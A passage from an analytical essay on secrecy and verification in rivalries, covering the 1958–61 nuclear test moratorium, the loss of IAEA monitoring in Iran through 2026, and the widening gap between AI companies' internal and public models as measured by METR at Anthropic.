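Fisk's panel found in March that the Soviet Union could have tested secretly, but that intelligence did not support the idea that it had. Critics were still not satisfied by summer. Edward Teller, the best-known advocate of the hydrogen bomb, publicly maintained that Soviet underground tests had continued throughout the halt. Since February, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to resume testing unless the talks quickly produced an agreement. In a July Gallup poll, Americans favoured resuming tests unilaterally by more than two to one.

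In June Kennedy announced a second panel, led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Its conclusion, in the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, begins "We do not know". Analysts had noticed some suspicious activity, but the panel judged it "equally compatible" with work unrelated to nuclear tests, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of about 1. The panel added that the Soviet Union could have tested underground without leaving any trace for American intelligence to find.

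Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, agreed on 3 August that the intelligence was inconclusive, according to an editorial note to a letter by Harold Brown of the Defense Department. Norris Bradbury, the director of the other weapons laboratory, Los Alamos, and his colleague Carson Mark did not believe the Soviet Union had been testing. Mark thought that any tests small enough to hide could not have changed the strategic balance much.

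The Panofsky panel also advised that no American weapons test was so urgent that a reasonable delay would matter. Kennedy asked its members what they would do if the Soviet Union was honestly observing the moratorium and would respond to American underground tests by testing in the atmosphere. Panofsky and Bradbury said they would not resume testing, while John Foster of Livermore said he would.

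No proof of a secret Soviet test has since come to light, but the open tests of autumn 1961 gave a weak clue to whether there had been any. American analysts reasoned in the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961) that if Moscow had tested secretly, it would use some of the new tests to exploit the results. Two months later, according to Goodby's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), the intelligence official Herbert Scoville told senior colleagues that the first tests analysed showed only moderate improvements, although later ones were more impressive. A long secret programme would probably have produced better results at the start of the series, but a few small tests might have had no visible effect on it.

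### The American experiments

The United States, meanwhile, was running secret experiments that came close to what the moratorium prohibited. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how they began. A hydrogen bomb is set off by a smaller fission bomb inside it, in which conventional explosives squeeze uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction starts. In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers calculated that in several weapons, an accident that set off the explosives at a single point might cause a nuclear explosion. This cast doubt on the safety of four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958. The military halted some production and tightly restricted how crews could handle the weapons.

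Designers would normally have settled the question with a test. Los Alamos proposed instead to fire the explosives around too little nuclear material to react, then add more in small steps until instruments detected the first signs of a reaction. The plan limited any nuclear energy released to the equivalent of one pound of high explosive. Bradbury insisted that his staff had to know both that the work was honest and that the president fully understood it. Eisenhower approved, and the message that reached Los Alamos on the last day of 1959 described the experiments as "not a nuclear weapon test".

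Los Alamos carried out 35 hydronuclear experiments from January 1960, in holes 50 to 100 feet deep at a remote site, and Livermore ran a smaller number in Nevada. Most released fission energy equivalent to a tiny fraction of a pound of high explosive. The largest at Los Alamos, in June 1961, released the equivalent of four-tenths of a pound.

Officials justified the experiments by their safety purpose and small size. The government had never defined a nuclear explosion, so Thorn and Westervelt define one as a release of fission energy that at least equals, gram for gram, the energy released by high explosive. None of the experiments met that definition. Eisenhower had also said publicly on 29 December 1959 that "laboratory-type experiments" would continue, but he did not describe them. Officials prepared an announcement in case they needed one, but few people outside Los Alamos knew about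 the experiments until Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, published a memoir in 1976.

The argument that these experiments were not weapons tests seems sound. They could contribute almost nothing to new designs, and they led to a safer version of a weapon that later fell on Spain in an air crash without a nuclear explosion. But they also rebuilt a team of experts that the United States would need when testing resumed. A Soviet agent who learned that Americans were secretly setting off explosives around plutonium would have had good reason to report a violation.

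The United States then loosened its own limit out of suspicion. In August 1961 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told the National Security Council that the Soviet Union might well be running laboratory tests of its own under a much higher limit. The minutes, published in the State Department's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*, record no evidence for this. Kennedy nevertheless raised the American limit from one pound to one ton. The decision shows how a vague rule can weaken without anyone breaking it. Khrushchev had told McCloy, in a discussion of chemical explosions, that "it all depends on what you mean by testing". Los Alamos never came near the new limit before the halt ended.

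### Two governments prepare in secret

The halt covered only explosions, so either side could prepare for tests without breaking it. From May 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission quietly readied its Nevada site. Ogle quotes General Austin Betts, who oversaw the commission's weapons work, warning that disclosure might make the United States look insincere in Geneva. Officials limited the number of people involved and charged some of the tunnelling to Vela Uniform, a research programme meant to help detect Soviet cheating by underground testing. By the end of the halt, Nevada had eight or ten sites ready for full-scale explosions. The secrecy was not very effective, since reporters toured the site in July and wrote about two of the tunnel complexes.

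Soviet preparations were larger and better hidden. Scoville estimated afterwards that Soviet designers had worked hard since 1958, that logistics for the series began in spring 1961, and that a heavy build-up in the north began around July. The September intelligence estimate dated the decision to test to late July. According to the estimate, the Soviet military wanted to test missile defences, among other weapons, and Khrushchev also wanted to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin.

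They also believed that the Soviet leaders had expected Washington to resume first and take the blame. Khrushchev told McCloy something similar at the end of July. He said that his scientists were pressing him to test, and that he had cheered them up by predicting that the Americans would soon resume and free them to do the same. That may have been a convenient story, but the prediction was reasonable. In August Kennedy told the National Security Council that the United States should clearly resume testing fairly soon, although he was inclined to wait because of the coming United Nations session. Each government suspected that the other would soon abandon the moratorium, and neither was far wrong. As in the repeated game, a government has little reason to hold back this year if its partner will probably quit next year.

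### The end of the halt

The first public sign that the Soviet Union would resume testing came on 28 August, when Soviet broadcasts warned aircraft to stay out of an area over Siberia. That same day the American ambassador in Geneva, Arthur Dean, presented new proposals for a treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS announced the resumption at seven in the evening on 30 August, Washington time. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, American officials already knew of the announcement through intelligence channels, and the White House released a reply about two hours after the broadcast. The telephone calls about the announcement all date from that evening, so the officials probably learned of it only hours in advance.

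The announcement blamed Western threats over Berlin and claimed that the United States was about to test underground. It also complained that France, an American ally that had not joined the halt, had kept testing. France had exploded its fourth bomb in the Sahara in April.

According to the foreword to Ogle's history, the Soviet Union then set off 45 explosions in 65 days, of which fourteen exceeded a megaton and the largest reached 63 megatons. The White House (1961) condemned the Soviet announcement as "atomic blackmail". Lombard (1961) reports in *Plowshare* that on 5 September, after the third Soviet atmospheric explosion, Kennedy ordered a return to laboratory and underground tests "with no fall-out". American underground tests began on 15 September, but the United States had dismantled its Pacific testing organisation during the halt and did not start a large atmospheric series until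 April 1962.

Hidden preparation had given the Soviet Union a lead of about seven months in atmospheric testing, although it exploded none of these bombs in secret. When American officials met in November, Seaborg was most worried that this could happen again under a treaty. Nobody could think of a clause that would prevent it. One diplomat suggested that the United States should prepare for tests too, but Seaborg did not think that feasible. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said that Washington would not accept another unpoliced halt to testing.

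### Why it lasted as long as it did

In the four cases of the repeated game, restraint could not start when monitoring was poor and temptation high. The test moratorium lasted almost three years even though monitoring of underground tests was very poor, probably because poor monitoring and high temptation applied to different tests. The most valuable tests, such as large explosions to develop and prove missile warheads, were easiest to carry out in the atmosphere, where monitors could detect them. Small underground tests were easy to hide but less valuable, and large ones required years of digging. The Panofsky panel thought that secret tests could give the Soviet Union technological superiority only after at least three or four years of extensive work, and the moratorium ended before then.

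Uncertainty about what a rival's spies knew may also have helped deter cheating. The State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* argued that Soviet planners would be deterred because they could not be sure what Western intelligence would discover. Fisk's panel expected a cheat to overestimate American intelligence capabilities, but both judgments were guesses about Soviet thinking.

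Whichever side resumed testing first would also suffer politically. American analysts had warned in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* that many governments would see new American tests as a step towards an accelerating arms race. The September estimate suggests that Soviet leaders timed their own announcement of renewed testing to come before a conference of neutral states could condemn testing.

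Suspicion alone did not end the moratorium. The United States had years of ambiguous signals, and both its public and its generals wanted to test, yet it did not resume testing first. The Soviet Union openly resumed testing when it was ready, for military and political reasons. This counts against the strongest version of the pessimistic argument, in which bad information alone soon ends restraint.

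The moratorium is a poor test of whether secrecy rises near a decisive capability, because both sides already had hydrogen bombs and no comparable advance was clearly in sight. Seaborg did tell Kennedy, in a late November letter printed alongside Goodby's minutes, that the Soviet gains could lead to "drastic, and possibly decisive" changes. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "Spell this out" in the margin. Soviet secrecy was also long-standing. Fisk's panel observed that it protected Soviet missiles from attack much as mobility protected American ones, which gave Moscow a reason to keep inspectors out whether or not it was cheating.

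### Three inspections or seven

The dispute over inspections continued after the moratorium ended. In April 1961 the United States and Britain asked for up to 20 inspections a year on each side's territory, then lowered the number to 12 in May. The Soviet Union offered three and rejected the idea that technical evidence should determine the number. According to Daley, the United States was asking for seven by early 1963 and Khrushchev was again offering three. Daley regards both figures as political judgements about how much doubt each government could tolerate.

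A rough calculation supports that view. Suppose that 60 Soviet earthquakes a year remain unidentified, that the Soviet Union secretly conducts three tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test at a site they visit. Three inspections would have a 14 per cent chance of catching at least one test, seven would have a 30 per cent chance, and 20 would have a 69 per cent chance. Real inspectors would choose sites more cleverly but might miss a test at a site they visited. Seven inspections would have been better than three, but neither number could have brought Washington close to certainty. Even a small risk of exposure might have deterred a government that expected to gain little from a few underground tests.

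Khrushchev considered such controls equivalent to espionage, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. The governments avoided it by leaving underground tests out of the treaty their foreign ministers signed on 5 August 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space (National Security Archive 2013). The United States could rely largely on its own instruments to detect atmospheric tests. Less than two years before the signing, Rusk's meeting had agreed to refuse an atmospheric ban without international controls.

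This explanation fits tests in space less well. In 1961 Fisk's panel had found that American monitors could detect almost nothing at very high altitudes, and satellites to watch for such tests were still being planned. But the panel also estimated that preparing for a test in deep space would cost roughly $100 million, with each launch after that costing at least another $10 million. Few weapons were worth testing at that price, so a ban on space tests, unlike a ban on underground tests, could work without good monitoring.

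## Iran's enrichment and the loss of inspection, 2018–2026

Iran let inspectors into its enrichment plants for years, whereas the Soviet Union kept them out throughout the test moratorium. Iran's case therefore provides dated measurements of how close the country came to making bomb material and how much outsiders could see.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, monitored the limits. Its inspectors could ask to enter the main enrichment plants every day and could follow the manufacture of new centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, while Iran was still complying with it. Exactly a year later Iran began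 to abandon its commitments step by step. The restraint therefore ended through an open decision, while monitoring was at its best.

### Capability and monitoring side by side

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share. Iran's power station at Bushehr uses uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. The early stages of enrichment take most of the work, so enriching uranium from 60 per cent to weapons grade takes relatively little more.

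Most of the figures in this timeline come from two IAEA reports titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), one issued on 31 May and the other in September.

| Date | Iran's capability | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 – May 2019 | Enrichment held to 3.67% | Everything the deal allowed |
| February 2021 | Enrichment up to 20% | Iran ends the extra inspection rights and closes its centrifuge workshops; visits to enrichment plants continue |
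| April 2021 | First 60% uranium, at Natanz | No change |
| June 2022 | 60% production continues | Iran removes all cameras and monitors installed under the deal |
| November 2022 | 60% production also begins at Fordow, an underground plant | Visits to enrichment plants continue |
| December 2024 | Fordow's output of 60% uranium rises to over 34 kg a month | Visits continue |
| 8 February 2025 | 274.8 kg of 60% uranium | Visits continue |
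| 17 May 2025 | 408.6 kg | Inspectors visit Natanz and Fordow later that month |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 kg | Last visits on 10 and 11 June; all inspection then stops |
| February 2026 | Unknown | Since the bombing, access to all but one of the undamaged sites and to no bombed site |
| November 2026 | Unknown | Only Bushehr, in the latest quarter |

Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, estimated that 440.9 kg could yield up to 10 bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). At that rate, about 44 kg a bomb, the stock grew by roughly three bombs' worth between early February and mid-May 2025.

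*Breakout time* is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran's at about a year. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it was probably less than a week. Building a usable weapon from the uranium would have taken longer.

A shorter breakout time weakens inspection even if access stays the same. Inspectors were at Fordow on 28 May 2025 and again on 10 June, perhaps with other visits in between. If breakout took a year, visits 13 days apart would have given them 28 chances to notice it. If it took less than a week, Iran could have started just after one visit and finished before the next. Inspectors could have asked to return sooner, and a refusal would have been a warning, but the monitoring that was adequate in 2016 no longer was in 2025. Similarly, in Gan's model of an AI pause, the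 other side must watch more closely when a cheat has a shorter route to success.

### Continuity of knowledge

Inspectors cannot watch all the uranium constantly, so they measure it and then rely on seals, cameras and records to show that nobody has moved or altered it since. The agency calls this unbroken record *continuity of knowledge*.

Iran interrupted the agency's record of its centrifuges in two stages. In February 2021 it stopped letting inspectors into the workshops that made them. It also stopped applying its Additional Protocol, an agreement that had let inspectors visit places Iran had not declared as nuclear sites. Some monitoring equipment stayed in place, but Iran did not respond to the agency's requests for access to it. Crisis Group quotes Grossi telling the agency's Board of Governors that this was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge,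 and that its confidence had been declining. In June 2022 Iran removed the equipment. By May 2025 the agency had concluded that it could never restore continuity of knowledge for centrifuges and their main parts, for heavy water, or for uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment.

Simple arithmetic explains why new access would not repair the loss:

$$\text{hidden} = \text{made} - \text{broken} - \text{shown}$$

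If Iran reopened every workshop, inspectors could count the centrifuges it showed them. But they would not know how many Iran had made or how many had broken during the years without cameras, so they could not work out how many were missing. Purchase records and staff interviews might narrow the range, but Iran would have had years to prepare both.

Even a small error in the count of centrifuges would matter. Before the bombing, Iran had more than 20,000 installed, and 350 advanced ones at Fordow, under 2 per cent of the total, produced most of the country's uranium enriched to 60 per cent. A secret plant with as many of these machines could produce the same amount if it had partly enriched uranium to start from.

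The record for the uranium itself lasted until June 2025. Inspectors verified the 60 per cent product each time Iran detached a full cylinder from the centrifuges, and by the end they had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg. In September the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium too. It called the matter urgent, whereas it had called the loss for the centrifuges irreparable. The difference makes sense, because the agency knows how much 60 per cent uranium Iran made and could weigh what is left. But the bombing may have buried or destroyed some of it. If inspectors found a tenth of the stock missing, about enough for one nuclear bomb, they might be unable to tell whether it lay under rubble or in a secret store.

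### Findings, a vote and an attack

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA also reported, in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for nuclear material and activities at three undeclared sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency judged that the sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Grossi told the Board on 9 June that the agency could not determine whether the material was still outside its supervision (IAEA, 2025).

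In a written reply, Iran blamed sabotage or another malicious act for the contamination at the sites. It added that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it has promised not to build nuclear weapons, does not forbid enrichment to 60 per cent, and that the agency was fully monitoring its 60 per cent stock. According to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, noted that 493 of the agency's 682 inspections across 32 states had taken place in Iran. Iran was right about the stock, but inspectors may learn nothing about an undeclared plant even if they visit the declared ones every week.

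On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was in breach of its obligations. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) quotes the resolution, which found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance. The resolution also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", but neither finding meant that Iran was building a bomb.

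The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* had predicted that Iran would answer a censure by expanding its nuclear work or reducing cooperation, as it had done before. On the day of the censure vote, Iran told the agency that it would set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and install more advanced centrifuges at Fordow. The agency scheduled an inspection of the new plant for the next day, but Israel attacked Iran that day and the inspection never took place. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later.

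Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate in March 2025 that American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. When Israel attacked, its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons. Trump said a few days later that he did not care what Gabbard had said and that he thought Iran had been very close to a bomb.

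Gabbard's assessment is compatible with a breakout time of less than a week, because a country can have the means to produce the material for a bomb quickly without having decided to build one. The stock of 60 per cent uranium is also weak evidence of a decision, since a government would accumulate it whether it wanted a bomb or something valuable to trade. The British Admiralty confused capacity with intent in 1909, when it treated German industrial capacity as a German plan. But Iran's capacity was far more dangerous than a few early battleship contracts, and waiting for proof of a decision might have left too little time to react.

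### After the bombing

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi on 13 June that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material out of an inspected site. Moving uranium to protect it from bombs would look the same in satellite images as hiding it from inspectors, and the agency soon had almost no other evidence. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

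The suspension was only partial. In September Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. UN sanctions resolutions that the 2015 deal had set aside came back into force on 28 September, but inspectors still made ten visits to undamaged sites during October and November. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution demanding full compliance, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. Yet Iran opened several more undamaged sites over the next three months. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged site except one power station in an early stage of construction, as the agency reported in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

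Iran refused inspectors access to any site that had been attacked. It told the agency on 2 February that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations" while threats continued. The argument is self-serving, but it fits Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, since a report on what survived at a bombed plant would help an air force plan another attack.

Like Japan's refusal in 1938, Iran's refusal to admit inspectors was weak evidence, because a government that feared attack would probably have kept them out whether or not it was secretly enriching uranium. But outsiders also had nothing to reassure them.

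The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) describes how neither the agency nor American and Israeli intelligence could confirm where the 60 per cent uranium was. Because of this uncertainty, some observers worried that Iran might rush to make weapons-grade metal or even a crude bomb. Meanwhile, Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reported an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that the strikes had left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade output at the three known plants. The bombing had thus greatly reduced Iran's likely capability but made the worst case much harder to rule out. Proposals to sabotage rival AI projects have the same drawback.

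The fourth enrichment plant added to the uncertainty. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, from the same institute, judged that Iran had meant to put the plant inside the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had also stored highly enriched uranium. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance. It asked to inspect the tunnels and the plant, and Iran replied that both had been attacked. The vehicles might have been moving uranium, clearing rubble or bringing in guards.

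Grossi reported the traffic to the Board on 27 February, along with unexplained work at the bombed enrichment sites. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) covered the finding that afternoon. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day.

### The 2026 war and the present state of inspection

The second attack was unlikely to have been a response to the agency's alarm, because a war on that scale takes far longer than a day to prepare. The targets also suggest wider aims. According to the Associated Press, the attacks killed Khamenei and other senior officials and struck command posts, air defences, airfields, and missile and drone launch sites. The agency also saw damage to the entrance buildings at the Natanz nuclear site and severe damage to a heavy water plant. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva two days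 before the war, with Grossi present to advise on verification.

On 9 March Grossi said more than half of the highly enriched uranium was at Isfahan. His inspectors could not verify it, and in June the agency reported that it could provide no information on the size, composition or location of the stock.

The United States and Iran reached a memorandum to end the war that month. It called for Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, according to American officials quoted in the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The two sides soon disagreed about inspections. Grossi said the memorandum required access for his inspectors, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to grant it, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors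 access to Iran* reports that Tehran meant to keep key sites closed until a final deal.

There is still no final deal. The war itself seems not to have fully ended, since Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) was still discussing in October what Iran might have to do to end it. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance wrote to Iran's security chief proposing direct talks. Araghchi answered that Iran saw no need to meet the Americans at this stage, and on 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal. The security chief has also ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad under any agreement, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

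The IAEA now inspects less in Iran than it did before the 2026 war. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the latest quarter inspectors visited only Bushehr, which the 2025 strikes had left undamaged. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month but has not seen Iran's for about 18 months. In November it again reported regular traffic at the Isfahan tunnels. According to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026), the agency also said it did not know exactly where the new enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

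Iran told the agency in November that it would not discuss resuming inspections while Trump was threatening further attacks. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency had to keep what it learned confidential. Britain, France, Germany and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. That does not address Iran's objection, which is about the threat of attack.

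Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, argued that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). He has a point about the uranium, which inspectors were still verifying until the bombing, but not about the centrifuges, which the agency lost track of years before any airstrikes on the enrichment plants.

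### Concealment or bargaining?

In one reading, Iran reduced monitoring as it approached the ability to make a bomb, and its enemies attacked because they assumed the worst about what they could not see. In the other, Iran cut access openly to pressure countries that had abandoned or failed to honour the 2015 deal, and it was bargaining rather than hiding a breakthrough.

Each cut in inspectors' access followed a political event more closely than a technical advance, which suggests that Iran was bargaining, at least until June 2025. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law ordering the first cut unless the other parties eased sanctions. When the cut took effect in February 2021, Iran had not yet produced any uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Iran removed the cameras in June 2022, in the same week that the Board criticised it over undeclared uranium, and it ended the Cairo agreement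 on the day of a Board resolution.

Iran also let inspectors stay where its capability was growing fastest. They recorded its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent as it rose by almost half in just over three months in early 2025. From February 2025, Iran helped the agency apply stricter checks at a fuel plant. A government has to let the other side see its uranium if it wants to trade it away, but has every reason to stop inspectors from weighing it if it is about to make a bomb.

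The IAEA needed the access Iran withdrew in 2021 to find a secret programme. Without access to the centrifuge workshops it could not count centrifuges, and without the Additional Protocol it could not visit suspicious places that Iran had not declared. Iran also stopped following a rule requiring it to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one. The IAEA therefore learned of the Isfahan enrichment plant only on 12 June 2025. These cuts in access looked worse because the agency believed Iran had run an undeclared programme before. Some Iranian officials may have supported the cuts to keep a secret option open, and others to gain leverage.

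Iran probably acted mostly to gain bargaining power before the bombing, and much of what it has done since probably reflects fear of attack. Neither motive requires a breakthrough, so the case does little to support the idea that states conceal more as a decisive capability gets close. It strongly supports the second part of the pessimistic argument, that secrecy makes the evidence less informative whatever its motive. Inspectors would still lack the missing centrifuge records even if Iran had only wanted sanctions relief.

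It is harder to show that poor evidence led to attack. In June 2025 outsiders knew the size of the 60 per cent stock to within a few kilograms, and inspectors had been at Natanz two days before Israel struck it. Good information about a large and growing stock was enough to alarm Israel. Better access to workshops and undeclared sites might have made Netanyahu's claim about weapons work easier to test, but it would not have lengthened a breakout time of less than a week. The February 2026 war fits the worst-case reading much better, because by then nobody could verify the stock at all, but that war also had aims that no inspection could have satisfied.

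## AI companies and their unreleased models, 2019–2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that it would share more of its work on safety. Both predictions have largely come true, at OpenAI and at some of its rivals. The leading AI companies now reveal little about how they train their models, and they use their best models internally before selling them. Yet some also publish long risk reports and let a few outsiders examine internal records.

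The history of these companies can show whether developers conceal more as they come to think a decisive capability is near, and what outsiders lose as a result. The most likely such capability is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. Because the companies have not agreed to hold back, their history cannot show whether secrecy ends restraint.

### Papers, training details and weights

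In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for spam and fake news. It released the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, in four stages, each with a larger version of the model. The full version came out in November, after OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI also held back the training data and training code at first, although its paper described the model's design from the start.

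OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, but the GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, the mix of text it was trained on and the amount of computation used. The GPT-4 report of March 2023 gave none of these, and OpenAI cited competition and safety as the reasons. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason, though he expected safety to become as important.

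In 2017, Google had published the transformer, the design behind all these models. The Financial Times reported that by April 2025 the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Its researchers told the newspaper that the laboratory had become reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look bad.

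The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. Part of that fall may not reflect a change in behaviour, because the researchers had changed both the questions and the list of companies. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computation and the effects of their products. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, which suggests that secrecy is largely a choice. Meta, for example, reported in 2024 that its largest Llama 3 model had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

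Some companies still release their models' weights. The Next Web reported that the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, after removing material on cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. In December, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI models, calculated that Kimi was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. Anyone can test an open-weight model without its maker's permission, so outsiders can establish a minimum for what AI can do.

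Alibaba, another Chinese company, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights, according to Bloomberg. The launch is weak evidence of growing secrecy, because Alibaba had also withheld the weights of earlier Max models while releasing those of smaller models.

### Measuring the internal-public gap

The best measurements of the gap come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two or three full-time people spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither requested nor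 received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

Anthropic combines those scores in an index called AECI, its version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. According to the notes in *Epoch AI*, the method is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. In its usual form, the share *s* of a benchmark's tasks that a model gets right is

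$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets half the tasks right. Statisticians choose the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once, which puts every model on one scale. Anthropic uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

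Anthropic began publishing its internal index, the ECI, with its Claude Mythos Preview model, but only as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* relies on values read off it.

METR's report lists four models that Anthropic never released, the oldest from 2022. The newest, Model 4, scored 178.6, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). The released models Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 174.5 and 172.5. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, so Model 4's 4.1-point lead over Opus 5.5 equals about seven weeks of progress.

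The gap between public and internal models shrinks with every public release and grows with every new internal model, so a comparison on a single date could mislead. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's plot to calculate the gap for each day from late February to late September 2026, counting an internal model from the date most employees could use it. The average was about 5 points, or 5.4 after adjusting for a period when Anthropic had rolled back its public model Fable. Five points is about two months of progress at the current rate, or four months at the earlier rate of 15 points a year.

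Two months is shorter than the seven months OpenAI took to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model in August 2022. The two cases involve different companies and measures, but they don't suggest that the delay has grown. The capability gap can still widen while the delay stays the same. A two-month delay meant a gap of 2.5 points at Anthropic's earlier rate of improvement and means 4.8 points at the current rate.

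The index is also becoming less reliable for the best models. Model 4 got more than half the tasks right on all 15 benchmarks it took, so in the formula its capability exceeded the difficulty of every one. Tests this easy don't distinguish well between strong models. METR also found that faulty or extremely hard tasks distorted three of the 15 benchmarks, and leaving those out raised Model 4's score by 1.1 points, more than a quarter of its lead over Opus 5.5. Monitoring can therefore get worse near a breakthrough even without secrecy, because no one has written hard enough tests.

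### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The index alone gave 1.9, and other reasonable analyses of it gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that either Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

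METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to more open-ended work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times in October. METR gave the polls little weight because a researcher can set up experiments much faster and still have to wait for the computers to run them.

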